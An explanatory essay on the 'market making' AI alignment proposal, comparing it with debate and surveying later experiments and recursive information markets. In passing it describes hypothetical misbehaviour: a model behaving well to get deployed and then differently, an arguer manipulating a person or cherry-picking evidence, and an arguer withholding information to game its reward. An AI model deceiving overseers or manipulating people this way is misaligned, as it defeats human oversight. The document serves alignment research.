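A debate about the sum of 1,024 numbers needs about ten rounds of halving, as in the example about counting primes. The judge can skip the undisputed halves because the opponent had every reason to object to them and didn't. Market making has no such opponent. The arguer's only goal is to move the prediction, so the person has no reason to believe its claim about 512 numbers at once. The arguer has to build the total from sums of pairs, which takes 1,023 additions. For a list of *N* numbers, the length of a debate grows with the logarithm of *N*, while the market-making transcript grows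 with *N*.

Shah made the same point in terms of complexity theory. Market making seemed able to handle only problems in NP, where a person can be given a complete solution to check, while debate can handle problems in PSPACE.

Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the predictor's own answers to other questions. The person would then accept only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number in it is that number.
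- The sum of a longer list is *z*, because the predictor's most likely answer is *x* for the first half and *y* for the second, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

Suppose the predictor says the list 3, 5, 2, 6, 4, 1, 7, 2 adds up to 31, but gives 16 for the first four numbers and 14 for the last four. The arguer quotes those two answers, and the person adds them and gets 30. If the predictor had been wrong about the first half, the arguer could have corrected it the same way when that half was the question, by quoting the sums of its two pairs.

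The proof starts from the shortest lists. The predictor must be right about single numbers, or the arguer could profit from the first kind of argument. It must then be right about pairs, since the person can add two correct numbers, and so on up to the full list. A fully trained predictor therefore gives the correct total immediately, and the person never needs to read more than one short argument. But for 1,024 numbers, the predictor has to learn the sums of 2,047 lists, counting every half, quarter and single number.

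In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger extended this idea from sums to other problems. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) updated the results and put market making in EXP, a class that contains everything in PSPACE. If arguments can also include references to texts too long for the person to read, market making can handle any yes-or-no problem that some computer program is guaranteed to settle eventually.

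These results assume a perfectly trained predictor and a person who ignores all but the approved kinds of argument. They also describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, which is a poor guide to what people can do. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* pointed out that a person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type classified as hard in complexity theory, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is classified as easy.

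### Arguments that go round in circles

Shah's main reply was that the person would be relying on predictions they can't check. If the arguer quotes a wrong prediction, the person will reward a wrong answer, and training will make the predictor worse. Claims about a list of numbers avoid this problem because each depends on claims about shorter lists, until the lists are short enough for the person to check directly, but most claims can't be broken down this neatly.

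Shah gave an example in which two false claims support each other. The arguer's justification for 8 − 5 = 2 is that the predictor outputs 2 + 5 = 8, and its justification for 2 + 5 = 8 is that the predictor outputs 8 − 5 = 2. Anyone can spot the mistake in sums this small, but Shah asks readers to imagine equations so long that the person can check only the step from one to the other, which is valid both times.

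The case for the remote-control link could easily become circular. The arguer might say that the link is safe because the utility's emergency plan would contain any failure. When asked about the plan, it might say that the plan is adequate because the link is safe, so the utility will hardly ever need the plan. A manager who hears about the link in March and the plan in September may not notice that each claim depends on the other.

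Debate offers some protection, because the judge sees a whole chain of reasons and the opponent can point out if it is circular. One commenter suggested giving debaters a small penalty for each claim they ask to examine further, so that a debater whose reasons never reach anything checkable would lose.

Hubinger thought that, in principle, a person could insist on smaller claims for any question a computer can answer. Shah compared this to saying that a person could, in principle, write down a perfect description of everything they want. Another commenter was more hopeful about training. If people know that the predictor learns easy cases first, they should find arguments from easier cases more convincing, and correct answers would gradually spread to the harder ones. But it is often unclear which of two cases is easier, as with the emergency plan and the link.

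Shah acknowledged that circles may not matter. There are usually many ways to argue for a true claim, and it would be surprising if they all failed in a way that supported the same wrong answer. Both researchers wanted to see experiments.

### When the prediction settles on a wrong answer

Even without circles, the arguer can benefit from misleading evidence. In another of Shah's examples, the arguer tells the person that it picked two of 100 numbers at random, got 20 and 30, and estimates the total at 2,500. It actually chose two of the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger answers that a later argument can expose the trick, so a predictor that predicts the exposure will give the first argument no weight. This works only if such an argument exists and fits in the transcript.

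Market making also depends on the person continuing to read the arguments. A commenter, Ofer, described an opening argument so manipulative that it fixes the person's opinion and persuades them to ignore everything after it. The prediction would then settle at once and no correction could change it, a weakness that debate shares.

Shah also pointed out that the prediction may never settle, because for every answer, including the right one, the arguer may be able to say something that would lead the person to give a different one.

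Another commenter asked what the predictor would do with a question that takes people far longer to think through than any in its training. For example, an educated person asked in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea would have faced a question that people still debate. Hubinger couldn't say what a predictor would do in such a case, but guessed that the model would try to deceive its developers if they simply scaled up the methods in use at the time of the exchange.

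### Why the arguer must not plan ahead

Market making resembles an earlier scheme by the researcher Katja Grace, called "How to buy a truth from a liar". As Hubinger describes it, Grace proposed paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano eventually rejected the idea because the liar would earn the most by splitting the information into tiny pieces. If you paid £10 for each change of mind, a liar who split one fact into eight pieces would earn £80 instead of £10.

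Hubinger's arguer earns more the further it moves the prediction, so it gains nothing by splitting a single argument into pieces. Moving the prediction from 70% to 30% earns 40 points, whether it takes one step or ten. But an arguer with information supporting both sides can earn more by releasing it gradually.

Suppose there are two reasons to reject the link and two to accept it, all equally strong, and the prediction starts at 50%. One reason against the link lowers it to 10%, and adding the second lowers it only to about 1%. An arguer that maximizes only its gain in the current round gives both reasons against the link, then both reasons for it, and gains about 49 points each time, or about 98 in total. An arguer that plans ahead gives one reason against, one for, the other against and the other for. Each reason moves the prediction 40 points, between 50% and 10%, so the arguer gains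 160 in total.

A well-trained predictor would learn to expect the missing reasons and stay near 50%. An arguer that plans ahead therefore also gains by being unpredictable, and Shah used an example with coins to argue that this could keep the predictor from reaching the truth. The person must estimate how many of a large number of tossed coins landed heads, but can look at only one coin per argument. Each unseen coin counts as half a head, so every coin the arguer reveals moves the estimate by half a head. If the predictor gave the true total from the start, the arguer would get no reward. The arguer can keep the predictor uncertain, and keep getting rewarded, by revealing a coin in some rounds and staying silent in others.

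The example also shows that the forecast depends heavily on the length of the transcript. If 70 of 100 coins are heads and there are only three arguments, the person's estimate can't rise above 51.5, so a good predictor will forecast 51.5.

Hubinger replied that the silent arguer accounts for how its own past behavior has shaped the predictor. The proposal needs a *myopic* arguer, which treats the predictor as fixed and tries only to reduce its loss in the current round. Such an arguer would immediately release everything that pushes the prediction in its chosen direction. Shah still doubted that training would lead the predictor to the true number of heads.

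Hubinger sees the need for myopia as an advantage. A model that plans across many training questions could behave well to get deployed, then behave differently. Debate models also must not plan beyond the current debate, but they have to plan within it, and it is hard to tell from outside where a model's planning stops. With a myopic arguer, developers only have to check whether it plans over several steps at all, which Hubinger thinks is easier.

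Hubinger would make this check by asking the predictor itself whether either model is planning ahead, and would add a penalty to the losses if one is. Each argument would also come with a stored copy of the arguer that wrote it. In the next round, the arguer could question that copy or examine its internal workings to expose a lie. If lies are always caught, they stop moving the prediction, so the arguer gets no reward for them.

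This method requires developers to make two models safe. The predictor needs monitoring too, because it is the model they will use. Once arguments can quote the predictor's answers, a prediction can help bring about the conclusion it predicts. Hubinger acknowledged that nobody knew whether these safeguards would work.

### What researchers have built

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) describes a small working version built for a course on AI alignment. It shows that freely available language models can play both roles. But it leaves out the training, so neither model learns from its losses, and Holmes says the project doesn't evaluate whether the method is effective.

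*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 16 models. The same model played both predictor and arguer. The predictor made a claim, explained its reasoning and gave a probability. The arguer then wrote one sentence meant to move that probability as far as possible, without making anything up. Asked, for example, whether it was wrong to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid, the predictor began at 0%. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of each other.

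The table shows the average change in accuracy between the first judgment and the last, in percentage points.

| Questions | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday moral dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge and common sense | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Basic moral intuitions | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

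The results vary a lot around the averages. Of the 80 combinations of model and question type, 58 improved and 22 got worse. One medium-sized Qwen model gained 20 points on the justice questions, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy on four of the five types. Gho and colleagues suggest that small models can't make good use of the arguments and large ones have less room to improve. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but give few details of that comparison.

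The experiment differs considerably from Hubinger's proposal. The models received instructions but no training, and no person gave a final answer. The predictor tried to answer the question correctly, whereas Hubinger's predictor tries to forecast somebody else's answer. The arguer may also have contributed little to the improvement, since the experiment didn't test whether a model would improve as much by reconsidering its answer several times on its own. The stopping rule was loose as well. It would treat predictions of 45%, 55% and 64% as settled, even though the first favors no and the other two favor yes.

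Gho and colleagues assumed that both models would act in good faith, and every question had two possible answers. None of the questions combined a good part with a bad part, so the results don't show whether the method can separate them.

#### Paying for information that corrects other information

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, start from the problem that buyers can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and no longer need to pay once they have seen it. In an earlier system, the Information Bazaar, an AI agent inspects the information and decides whether to buy it on the buyer's behalf.

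The seller may still know something that the agent doesn't. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the seller has two facts. The first raises the chance to 40%, but both together raise it to only 20%. If the buyer pays according to how much better their forecast now looks, measured on a logarithmic scale, the seller earns log(0.4 ÷ 0.1) for the first fact alone and log(0.2 ÷ 0.1), half as much, for both, so the seller will withhold the second. An adviser paid the same way would report that the remote-control link had passed a year's trial and leave out that a dangerous link would probably have passed too.

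Their *recursive inspection protocol* lets the agent return to the market before it buys and ask for information about the information on offer, then for information about that, down to a fixed depth. A second seller could then earn money by explaining why the trial proves so little.

The agent must also remember what it bought along the way. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, a buyer is choosing between rice and legumes. One seller offers the fact that raw legumes are toxic, and another offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent used the second fact only to decide whether to buy the first, and then forgot it, the buyer would choose rice even though boiled legumes were better. They prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with their protocol as with any other that makes the final choice using only purchased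 information.

They propose a different mechanism for training AI models, which they describe as a generalisation of Hubinger's. Copies of a model add pieces of information one at a time, and after each piece the person notes what they would now do. At the end, the person uses everything they have learned to work out the reward for each piece:

reward = value of the choice after the piece − value of the choice before it − cost of the piece

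Hubinger's arguer earns a reward for any change of mind, but here a change for the worse earns a negative reward. Suppose the water utility was going to adopt the whole package, but switches to the schedule alone after one copy shows that it works without the link. If the utility concludes at the end that the link has a 1% chance of failing, the copy has improved the choice from £3.3m a year to £4.0m and earns £0.7m, less the cost of the information. A copy that talked the utility back into the package would lose the same amount. This directly rewards splitting a package, as long as the person's list of choices includes the parts.

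Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a server that runs the inspection protocol but report no experiments with either mechanism. They show that the training mechanism can suppress the truth when it is expensive to defend. In their example, one piece of information correctly points to the better choice. A second, cheap piece wrongly discredits the first, and a third would rebut the second but costs 100 times what the right choice is worth. The first copy can predict this, so it provides no information.

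The water utility could easily face the same situation. If a copy correctly warned of a 1% yearly risk of failure, it would be easy to reply that the link had run for a year without trouble. Answering that reply properly could take hundreds of years of operating records from similar links, which would probably cost more than the £0.7m a year the warning was worth.
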